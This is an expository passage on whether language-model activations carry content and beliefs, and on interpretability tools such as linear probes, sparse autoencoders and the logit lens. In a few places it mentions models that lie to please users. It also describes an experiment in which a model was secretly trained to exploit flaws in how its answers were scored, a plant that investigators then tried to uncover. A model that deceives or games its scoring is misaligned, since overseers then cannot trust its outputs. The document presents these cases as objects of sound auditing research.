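Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, settles such cases by looking at whatever uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that give different alarm calls for different predators. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Each call represents the situation in which the response would help them survive. Similarly, swimming where the magnets point helps a bacterium only when that takes it away from oxygen. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set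 of lecture notes, attributes to her the view that the magnets represent the direction away from oxygen, not north.

In a network, the later layers are the consumers of a direction, and selection by the loss plays the role that evolution played for the bacteria. Suppose the later layers respond to a high value along the direction by making accurate continuations more probable. Pretraining selects for this response only to the extent that it helps predict what the author writes next, so Millikan's approach seems to favour "what a reliable speaker would say" over "true" as the direction's content.

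The bacteria benefit from the water itself, and the magnetic field matters only because it guides them there. Similarly, pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and facts matter only because they help it do so.

Functions can also explain how a model could misrepresent a sentence it never saw in training. Millikan distinguishes functions that an item has through the history of its own kind from "derived" functions, which come from the devices that produce the item (Millikan, 1989, *In Defense of Proper Functions*). The standard example is a chameleon whose skin takes on a pattern no chameleon has had before. The pattern still has the function of matching the surface underneath. Similarly, an activation can be new even though the weights that produced it have a long history of training.

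A state can therefore be wrong without being useless, but Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's later appeal to learning doesn't guarantee that misrepresentation is possible. On Dretske's account, a state acquires the function of indicating something when learning gives the state control over behaviour because it indicated that thing. One reason to agree with Slater is that if a state would have responded to myths during training, it already indicated only "true, or a popular myth". Learning could then have given it the function of indicating just that.

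### Shea's account

Nicholas Shea's theory combines information, use and history. Rupert (2021) summarises it in a commentary that shares its title with Shea's book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*. A system has a task function when it produces an outcome across varied inputs and circumstances, and when evolution, learning, or the outcome's contribution to the system's persistence has stabilised its tendency to do so. The system can exploit relations between its internal states and the world, such as correlations, or a match between the structure of the states and the structure of some part of the world. The relation that best explains how the system came to perform its task successfully determines a state's content.

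Rupert's illustration is close to a machine-learning classifier. People learn to sort images into two kinds and develop internal units whose activity corresponds to particular images. Because this correspondence holds during training, they often sort correctly and receive a reward, which entrenches their way of sorting. The units therefore represent those images.

To apply this to the truth direction, we need to choose a task. Suppose developers finetune the model to answer factual questions, many of them about popular myths, and reward it according to a carefully checked key. The later layers use the direction to choose between answers. The direction's correlation with truth can explain why these answers earned rewards, but its correlation with popularity can't, since following popularity would often have led to the wrong answer. If the task is instead to continue web pages, the best explanation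 of the model's success may be the direction's correlation with what a certain kind of author writes. Landau and Keren likewise doubt that one can assess a state's content without reference to any task.

Rupert objects that Shea ties content too closely to success. Cognitive science also uses representations to explain delusions, or why someone throws a broken can-opener across the room, although such behaviour neither clearly succeeds nor clearly fails. The objection has less force for a network during training, because the loss measures success exactly. It matters more once people use the released model for tasks that no loss measured.

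Theories that rely on history face another objection. In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a man. This "Swampman" behaves like the original, but on these theories his states would represent nothing, because he has no history. A set of random weights that happened to match a trained model's would raise the same problem. Landau and Keren report Shea's answer that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from the results. In his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), Shea had already argued that the content of a network's states depends on its inputs, its outputs and how it developed. He defended this view by asking why we attribute content at all. If we do so partly to explain how a system came to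 succeed, it makes sense for content to depend on the past.

### Conceptual role

Conceptual role theorists look instead at how a system's states relate to one another now. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use the example of a postage stamp. A stamp need not be paper or even visible, and we can imagine intelligent ants using scents as stamps. They argue that we think of something as a stamp because of its connection with paying, letters and delivery. They conclude that we can't tell which meanings a model has from its architecture, training data or objective alone, and that we have to examine how its internal states interact.

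This suggests testing the truth direction against the rules of logic. If the direction represents truth, it should be active on "P and Q" only when it is active on both P and Q, and it should not be active on both a statement and its negation. Popularity doesn't follow these rules, since many people say that breakfast is the most important meal of the day and many say that it isn't.

These tests can reject "widely asserted", but they can't easily support "true", because a consistent set of falsehoods obeys the same logic as the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) make the general point in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, so something outside a network has to determine which one fits our world. Resemblance between internal states and the world isn't enough either. They discuss experiments by Patel and Pavlick in which GPT-3,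 an early large language model, saw a few colour words paired with numerical codes for those colours and then produced good codes for other colour words. The model's colour words evidently had much the same structure as the colours. But a structure-preserving mapping exists between almost any two sets of things if we are free to choose the relations, so a mapping alone doesn't make one set represent the other.

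### When training never separates the readings

If the model's developers had trained it only on an encyclopedia without errors, what was true would always have matched what a reliable speaker would say, so the training would not settle which of the two an internal state represents. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes the corresponding difficulty as the main objection to theories based on biological function. If functions are indeterminate, so are the contents they are supposed to fix. When a frog snaps at a fly, its internal state could represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing, because flies in the frog's past were usually all three.

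The usual reply relies on the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between "selection of" and "selection for", as Artiga (2011) explains in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*. In Sober's example, a child's toy sorts balls by letting only the smallest ones fall through its holes, and the smallest balls all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size, because a small red ball would have fallen through as well. We can apply the same test to training. If reliable authors had been wrong, pretraining would have fitted the model to what they wrote and not to the facts, which suggests that it selected the direction for tracking what they write.

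But the facts had a lot to do with what the authors wrote, whereas the colour of the balls had nothing to do with why they fell through the toy. The direction helped the model predict text because it tracked facts that had shaped the text. A correct explanation of why training kept the direction includes both that it tracked the truth and that it tracked reliable authors. There may be no further fact about which of the two it represents.

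On a historical theory, testing the finished model on new statements doesn't remove this indeterminacy. If the direction is active on the claim about 48 chromosomes, we learn how the model generalizes to a new case, but that case played no part in forming the direction. A conceptual role theorist can count the result as evidence about content, because on her theory content depends on what the state is disposed to do now. For Millikan or Shea, it would be more relevant to continue training on examples that separate truth from reliable opinion, which could give the same direction a more definite content. An auditor who can't do this should report both readings instead of choosing the more familiar one.

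All four descriptions may be wrong. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may have partly or wholly "alien" contents, because their training histories and standards of success are so unlike ours. A direction might track something we have no word for, such as a mixture of accuracy, formal tone and agreement with nearby sentences.

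### Whether a model trained only on text can refer to the world

Some critics think that a system trained only on text has no states about the world at all, and so no content to explain. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every unfamiliar symbol leads only to more symbols. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument in 2020 about an extremely intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns the statistics of the islanders' messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. But it has never seen a coconut, and its skill with the word "coconut" wouldn't help it pick one out. On this view the truth direction can't represent truth, because the model has no access to what would make a statement true.

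Piantadosi and Hill deny that meaning requires reference. We understand "perpetual motion machine" although there can't be one. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used them without knowing that they named the same object. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's conceptual role, so the octopus lacks only part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like. They also argue that a model can recover conceptual roles from text because those roles helped to produce the text, just as an astronomer can work out the law of gravity from the moon's movements. This is a good answer to the claim that such models have no meaning at all. It helps less with the truth direction, since a truth differs from a coherent falsehood in its connection with the world.

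Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that reference is essential and argue that models can achieve it. They distinguish several things that researchers call "grounding", such as linking words to sensory images, to other words or to a database. These all connect one representation with another, and only "referential grounding" connects a representation with the thing it is about. To show that sensory data wouldn't provide this connection, they imagine a network trained on complete recordings of everything that millions of people saw, heard and did. It would have rich links between words and images, but it would only be predicting the next piece of a recording, as a language model predicts the next word.

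Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a state refers to something when it carries information about that thing and when evolution or learning selected it for doing so. The information can arrive indirectly. Most people can think about enriched uranium only because they have heard of it from others. Text likewise carries information about the world from the people who wrote it. A critic could reply that people learn about uranium using concepts they acquired first-hand, such as metal, whereas a model trained on text has no first-hand concepts. In a later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this complete dependence on others makes models substantially different from biological organisms.

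Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on finetuning for the history of selection. They argue that models acquire the function of producing true answers because developers often reward answers that human raters consider truthful. A model can have this function even though it often fails, just as a prey animal's alarm can represent predators although most alarms are false. But the reward depends directly on what the raters believe, so the function may be to produce answers that raters accept. Rewards from a program that runs the model's code and checks the result would be better evidence for Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, because no one's opinion of the answer affects the score.

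They are more tentative about pretraining. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. It developed internal states that correspond to the positions of the pieces and help it predict legal moves. The rules completely determine which moves are legal, so the text can hardly misrepresent the game, whereas a newspaper can misrepresent the events it reports.

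This defence has not ended the dispute. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on the later post, points out that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller until it behaves successfully, and asks what the difference is. One could answer that there may be little difference, since Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that models have states with content, not that they have minds or understand anything.

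### Grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, attribute understanding to models and divide it into grades according to what the internal mechanism achieves. In "conceptual understanding", a model connects many descriptions of one thing through a single feature. In "state-of-the-world understanding", it connects features to represent particular facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. In "principled understanding", it replaces many memorised facts with a compact rule that explains them, as some small networks do when they learn arithmetic. One model can use all of these alongside cruder tricks, so we can't tell from a good answer which mechanism produced it.

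Their main example of the conceptual grade is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in many languages and to pictures of it, so it was sensitive to the bridge. It reached its highest values only when the bridge was present, so its content is unlikely to be something broader, such as "bridge" or "famous landmark". When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, so the feature affected the output. That intervention doesn't show whether the feature represents the bridge or talk about the bridge. The response to pictures is better evidence that it represents the bridge itself.

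A truth direction would have to pass similar tests. It should be active on true statements in many languages and styles, stay inactive on popular myths, and affect what the model does next. It would also need state-of-the-world understanding, beyond the conceptual grade, because a model can register that "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true only by comparing the sentence with a stored connection between Canberra and Australia. A direction that only registers whether a sentence sounds like an encyclopedia needs no such connection. Researchers could therefore distinguish the two kinds of direction by editing the stored connection, leaving the sentence unchanged, and checking whether the direction's value falls.

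## When an internal representation counts as a belief

A model may not believe the sentences that score high on a direction in its activations, even when researchers have good evidence that the direction represents whether a sentence is true and have ruled out popularity and the other alternative explanations. Perhaps nothing later in the network depends on the direction, or it distinguishes true from false sentences about cities but not about medicine.

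Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They are looking for something like an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or gives it a degree of confidence, and helps determine what the model writes. Each criterion can be met to a degree, and the better a representation does on all four, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

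Researchers look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs rely on rewards. An economist can offer someone a choice between a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a dollar if it snows, and her choice shows which she thinks is more likely. A model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, and nobody has that kind of access to a human brain.

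### Accuracy

A representation is accurate if most of the sentences it marks as true are true, on subjects where the model should get the answers right. Herrmann and Levinstein include this criterion because beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well, and false beliefs would rarely do that. Donald Davidson similarly advised interpreters of an unknown language to start by assuming that the speaker is mostly right, though this is safe only for simple matters such as whether it is raining, and not for difficult subjects like monetary policy.

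To test accuracy, researchers run the model on settled facts and on falsehoods, and count how many the representation classifies correctly. If the representation encodes degrees of belief, they can score each one by its squared distance from the sentence's truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). Giving a true sentence 0.9 is then an error of 0.01, and giving it 0.4 is an error of 0.36.

Developers could finetune a model trained on ordinary text to write novels set in an invented world with its own geography, chemistry and history. One direction in the model might then track what is true in that world. It could meet the other three criteria by being consistent, working for every subject and controlling what the model writes, yet fail on accuracy because it is wrong about most real places and substances.

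The criterion applies to the representation as a whole, so a few false beliefs don't violate it. A model trained only on false text is a harder case, because its errors would be reasonable given its evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but decided that reasonableness is usually too hard to test. They say the alternative might still work for models trained on specially made data. An auditor who has deliberately taught a model some falsehoods should therefore measure its accuracy on other subjects.

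### Coherence

A coherent representation respects the logical relations between sentences. It should also work for combinations of sentences and assign the same value to sentences that mean the same thing, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup".

If the values are degrees of belief, they should obey the rules of probability. For any sentences A and B,

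P(not A) = 1 − P(A)

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

The table applies these rules to two representations with invented values.

| Sentence | Coherent values | Incoherent values |
|---|---|---|
| A: Canberra is the capital of Australia | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Not A: Canberra is not the capital of Australia | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B: Canberra lies inland | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A and B | 0.75 | 0.60 |

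The values in the last column break both rules, since 0.90 and 0.40 add up to 1.30 instead of 1, and the value for "A and B" should be at least 0.70. But if researchers count anything above 0.5 as "true", this representation sorts all four sentences correctly. It could do as well on every other subject and also guide the model's answers, in which case it would fail only on coherence. Someone who bet on these values would pay 0.90 for a ticket worth 1 if Canberra is the capital and 0.40 for a ticket worth 1 if it isn't, so she would spend 1.30 and get back 1 whether or not Canberra is the capital.

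An auditor can test a model's coherence without knowing the correct answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's degrees of belief that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1.

Early attempts to read beliefs from activations failed on negation. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes were accurate, but the statements included hardly any negations. In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for another model and tested them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They report that accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negations. It stayed low even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. Guessing would score about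 50%, so the lowest results suggest that some probes had found a property that "not" doesn't reverse, such as whether the main words of a sentence usually occur together.

Burns and colleagues trained probes, without labels, to give a sentence and its negation values that add up to 1. When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt this method, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. A probe can make the values add up to 1 just by detecting the word "not", and some of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did roughly this.

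In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) describe later, more successful work by Bürger and colleagues, who found two relevant directions. One tracks truth in general, and the other depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. This could explain the early failures. Suppose a true sentence scores +1 on the general direction, and on the other direction +2 if it is affirmative and −2 if it is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences might add the two scores. It would then give +3 to a true affirmative sentence but −1 to a true negated one, which it would classify as false.

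### Uniformity

A uniform representation works the same way for every subject. A probe trained to read it from sentences about cities should also work on sentences about chemistry. Researchers can test for uniformity by leaving some subjects out of the probe's training and then measuring its accuracy on them.

Suppose a model distinguishes true sentences from false ones along one direction for geography and another for chemistry. Each direction is accurate and coherent within its subject, and the model uses both. Neither would help an auditor find out what the model believes about medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein say that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them.

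This makes uniformity different in kind from the other criteria. They call it a pragmatic requirement, and whether a representation meets it depends on the methods available. Someone who discovered a rule for finding the right direction for each subject could read the model's beliefs on every subject without any change to the model. A failure of uniformity may therefore reflect the limits of the probe more than a lack of beliefs in the model. They also cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the truth direction differed even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

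### Use

The model must also use the representation as one would use a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a rainy walk. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and it then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that the model uses the representation.

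A direction could be accurate, coherent and uniform without affecting anything the model writes. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case for a different property, how expert the model's audience was. Probes could read this property from the model's activations, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not change the model's behaviour in the expected way. The study concludes that the model encodes this state without acting on it. The model may also be using the same information in a form the probe missed.

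It is harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses a representation of grammar. If researchers change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". But the effect of a belief depends on what else the system is doing. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from a true belief, but they would write different things.

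### A test of all four criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four criteria to language models that predict text one token at a time. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream (the activations that each layer reads and adds to) and on single attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

Large models did well on accuracy. Steering the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence that the models use the representations the probes found. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that stayed consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief on some standard philosophical accounts. These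 include a minimal form of functionalism, which defines mental states by the role they play.

This is much better than the early probes' results. The weakest result is on coherence, where those probes also failed, so an auditor has more reason to trust such readings for plain statements than for negated or combined ones. The steering result shows that the direction has an effect, but steering along a direction for "sounds like an encyclopedia" might also change what the model writes. The steering result is evidence of belief only if the new behaviour is what a changed belief would produce.

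### Whether internal evidence is enough

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that language models satisfy the main conditions philosophers have placed on mental representation. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. The probes might have computed the board state themselves from traces of the moves, so the experimenters also edited the activations. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, which suggests that it used the representation to predict moves.

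Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about belief, which on nearly every theory also requires stable dispositions to act. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it best explains its behaviour, whatever is inside it. Representationalists require an internal state with the right content and the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein think the representationalist's question is easier to answer for a model, because researchers have complete access to its internals, while its behaviour provides more limited evidence than a person's.

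Friedman and Duede reply that a probe can't distinguish belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which here means treating a claim as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. An engineer may design a bridge on the assumption that every lorry is overloaded, though she knows that most aren't. Like a belief, her assumption is consistent, guides her work and applies to many bridges. But it depends on what is at stake, and she would drop it when estimating how many lorries will break the law. One has to watch her do both tasks to find out that she doesn't believe it.

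Probes test for the concepts researchers had in mind. In the Othello work, probes that classified squares as black or white gave very different results from probes that classified them relative to the player whose turn it was.

Defenders of internal evidence can answer that researchers could also read the activations in each of these situations. The criterion of use is already partly behavioural, and Friedman and Duede want to keep internal methods and combine them with tests of behaviour. The disagreement matters most when a probe marks a claim as true and the model acts as though it were false. The model might be lying, or the probe might be reading something other than belief. Varying the model's reasons to lie would help distinguish these explanations, and that requires behavioural evidence.

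Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how far behaviour alone can go. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which the players have hidden roles and one of them is the werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the answers they had held back. For a yes-or-no decision their formula was

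ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z))

where p is the probability that the model says yes, and α and β are fitted to each question. With α = 1.4 and β = 2, a model would say yes about 5% of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when z is 0.33 and 90% of the time when z is 0.6.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions, which suggests that one degree of belief was enough. This is good evidence that a strong model's answers about one case are consistent with each other. But all 16 prompts for a case gave the model the same information, so the main test shows only that the answers are stable across different questions. It doesn't show whether they stay stable across personas or under pressure from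 a user.

### A system that imitates many speakers

A language model learns from millions of authors who disagree with each other. It may continue a prompt with astrology or astronomy, depending on whether the prompt begins like an astrologer's column or an astronomy textbook. Sceptics such as Murray Shanahan argue that it is therefore a mistake to look for one set of beliefs behind the answers. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to models.

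They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs. We could then keep using the word "belief", but an auditor could infer little about the next conversation from a belief found in this one. Smolin and Wilder found some support for separating instances from the underlying model, since a model's degrees of belief changed meaningfully as it reasoned about a case.

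Alternatively, the model might have stable beliefs but tell different people different things because it sometimes lies in pursuit of a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. Without an independent measure of the model's beliefs, this reply could explain away any inconsistency, so a sceptic has reason to reject it.

The evidence on stability is mixed. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, found that larger models' stated beliefs passed consistency checks more often. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) found that size alone did not improve consistency, but further training on code and mathematics did. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to the prompt easily disturbed models' representations of beliefs.

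A model can also keep a character's beliefs apart from the facts of a story. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* (Steele et al., 2026) studied this in three open models. Suppose a character thinks a red box is blue. The models stored both colours in the same form, and a separate mechanism selected the one needed to answer the question. Moving the stored value from one role to the other shifted the answer 87% to 95% of the way.

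This result helps both sides. The stored colour doesn't indicate whose view it is, so a probe that reads only the colour can't show what the model accepts. But the models did distinguish what a character thinks from what the story states is true, and any system with its own view of the facts would need to make that kind of distinction. However, a model could do this for a story without having any view about the real world.

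A novelist can write an astrologer's lines without believing in astrology and still have beliefs of her own, so imitating many speakers doesn't rule out having beliefs. We know about the novelist's beliefs from what she does when she isn't writing dialogue. The closest equivalent for a model is to check whether the same claims guide its work across different personas when it writes code, plans a task or gives advice. If a claim guides the model's work only in its default persona, an auditor should limit the finding to that persona.

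### Whether a belief must begin with a judgement

Someone could object that a representation meeting all four criteria still isn't a belief, because a belief results from judging a claim to be true and training involves no such judgment. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained for with how it succeeds. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants, and it produced people who often track the truth because doing so helped. Tracking the truth can likewise help a model predict text.

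This reply works if we define belief by its role. The four criteria concern what a representation gets right and what it does, and none requires it to originate in a judgement, so a state can be a belief even if nobody ever judged it true. If we instead define belief as something only a judgement can produce, that state is not a belief, whatever role it plays.

The definition by origin would also exclude many human beliefs. Wittgenstein's pupil never judged that the earth existed in 1066, and if the Spinozan theory is right, people accept every claim before they assess it. A defender could require only that the believer be able to judge the claim later. The philosopher Grace Helton holds a view of this kind. On her view, people believe something only if they can change their minds in response to strong evidence against it.

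Goldstein and Levinstein apply Helton's view to models. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so its standing states can't change when a user presents new evidence. Its activations can change, and the model may give a different answer for the rest of the conversation. On Helton's view, a model might therefore have beliefs that are active during a conversation but no standing ones. Her condition concerns what a state can do, so it makes the role more demanding without again requiring an original judgement. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs would have to be over time.

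Suppose the bank's finetuning taught its loan model that applicants from one district default more often, and the model relies on this claim in many tasks. The model believes the claim by the standard of role but not by the standard of origin. It will turn down the same applicants whichever definition the auditor uses, so the auditor has to report the state either way. Neither definition justifies the claim, so someone still has to check the district's actual default rate.

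## Reading representations from a model's activations

An auditor who suspects that the bank's loan model relies on applicants' districts can train a probe for that property. If the auditor has only noticed that the recommendations seem odd, they first need a method that suggests what to probe for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides research on network internals in the same way. Concept-based work starts with concepts the network might use and looks for the components that correspond to them. Reverse engineering breaks the network into components and then tries to work out what each one does.

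If a well-designed probe for district does no better than chance, the layer probably doesn't hold that information in a form such a probe can read, but a list of ten thousand features may lack one for district because the method missed it. Probes test only for concepts chosen in advance, and Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that methods limited to a fixed set of concepts can miss new ones the model has learned. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition using a Fourier transform. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, so nobody would have thought to train a probe for it.

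### Linear probes

A linear probe needs activations from one layer for many examples, and a label y for each example, 1 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and w · h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The output p is the estimated probability that the example has the property. It is 0.5 when w · h + b is 0, and 0.9 when w · h + b is about 2.2. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient for w is (p − y)h, and does not change the model's own weights. This gives the researcher a probability for each input and a direction, w, along which the property seems to vary.

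Accuracy is easy to misread when a property is rare. If one application in a hundred comes from the district, a probe that always answers "no" is 99% accurate. Many researchers therefore report the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen example with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

A probe can also memorise the labels of individual words, since a layer may have thousands of numbers, enough for the probe to tell the words apart. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. The experimenter gives each word a random label, keeps it the same wherever the word occurs, and retrains the probe. Random labels are unrelated to what the words mean, so any accuracy above chance comes from memorising. Wang and colleagues subtracted a control score of this kind in their study of checkpoints.

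Suppose two researchers train probes to tell whether a word names an occupation, in data where half the words do. These figures are invented.

| Probe | Accuracy on occupations | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The first probe is more accurate but gives weaker evidence. It reaches 0.85 on meaningless labels, so memorising could account for nearly all of its 0.92. The second probe can hardly memorise, so most of its 0.90 must come from something that the activations for occupation words have in common. The first result can't establish that the model has such a pattern, but it doesn't rule one out. The researcher could use a simpler probe, or test the probe on words it wasn't trained on.

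Control tasks don't protect against confounding, because their random labels don't correlate with other features. A probe for district could have a large difference in the last column and still be detecting income. Sharkey and colleagues treat confounding as a separate problem. It also explains why early truth probes failed on negated sentences.

### Sparse autoencoders

The most obvious way to break a network into parts is to take its individual units, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Feldhus and Kopf explain this by superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It needs no labels, only activations from a large body of text, and computes

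f = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D f + c

The encoder E turns the activation h into a longer list of feature values f, and the decoder D uses them to build ĥ, an approximation of h. Each column of D is a direction of length one that belongs to one feature. Training lowers

L = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ_i f_i

where, as in the crosscoder, the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises active features, at a price set by λ. For each input, the researcher gets a short list of active features and their strengths, and still has to work out what they stand for.

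The features depend on the dictionary's size as well as the model. Suppose mortgage applications produce the activation (1, 0.5) and car loan applications produce (1, −0.5), so the first number is the same for all loans. With λ = 0.2, three dictionaries compare as follows.

| Features available | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Loan" | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| "Mortgage" and "car loan" | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
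| "Loan", plus one feature for each difference | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The autoencoder learns "loan" if it has room for only one feature, but with more room it does best by learning "mortgage" and "car loan" and dropping "loan", because training penalizes two active features more than one. Researchers call this feature splitting. An auditor who searched the larger dictionary for a feature that covers all loans would not find one, even though the model's activations have a number in common for every loan.

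The features also depend on the text the autoencoder was trained on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an experiment on a model whose makers had secretly trained it to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Automated investigators could discover this with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents that had planted the behaviour, but not with one trained on text that left them out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained their own sparse autoencoder on general text. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Giving it to the investigators did not reliably help.

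The error h − ĥ is the part of the activation not assigned to any feature. The penalty causes some of this error by making active features come out too weak. If a feature's true strength is a, then (a − f)² + λf is lowest at f = a − λ/2. Bernas and colleagues found that most of the variation in an activation made little difference to a model's predictions, so even a small error could leave out the part that affects them.

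A plain probe may well work better than a sparse autoencoder for a concept that an auditor can name and label. Feldhus and Kopf cite Smith and colleagues (2025), whose sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes. This isn't very surprising, since a probe uses the labels and the whole activation, while an autoencoder learns its features without labels and loses the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct. The reason to use sparse autoencoders is to find concepts that nobody thought to label, and for that they are only as good as the descriptions people give their features.

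### How researchers score descriptions of features

Researchers usually describe a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and asking a language model for a description of what they have in common, such as "legal clauses". In the most widely used test, a second language model, the simulator, uses this description to predict how active the feature will be on each token of some new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 and applied it to the 307,200 individual units of GPT-2 XL. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the descriptions scored 0.8 or more. Even a high score is ambiguous, because a capable simulator can make up for a poor description.

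Other tests compare the description with the inputs. Purity is high if the feature responds to most of the things that fit the description, and coverage is high if the description fits most of the things the feature responds to. If a feature responds only to liability clauses, the description "legal clauses" has perfect coverage but low purity, while "liability clauses in leases" has high purity but low coverage. Descriptions based on the strongest activations can also be wrong about the weaker ones, since a unit may represent different things at different activation strengths.

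The most demanding tests raise a feature's value and check whether the model's output changes as the feature's description predicts. These tests can reveal that a feature has no effect on the output, even when its description fits the inputs perfectly.

None of the input-based scores shows that training produced the pattern. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers. Text contains patterns, and a network with random weights preserves some of them in its activations, so an auditor should also score features from an untrained copy of the model for comparison.

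### Reading activations as words

A language model's last step turns its final activation into token scores with a fixed matrix, W_U. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, and norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before its final scores. The logit lens turns one activation into a ranked list of tokens and needs no training. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that this works only if a layer already stores a concept along the direction the concept will have at the output. The logit lens favours some tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails completely on some models, including BLOOM. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer that makes the reading match the model's final prediction. As a result, it tends to show the final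 answer at earlier layers, where an auditor would rather see the steps that lead to it.

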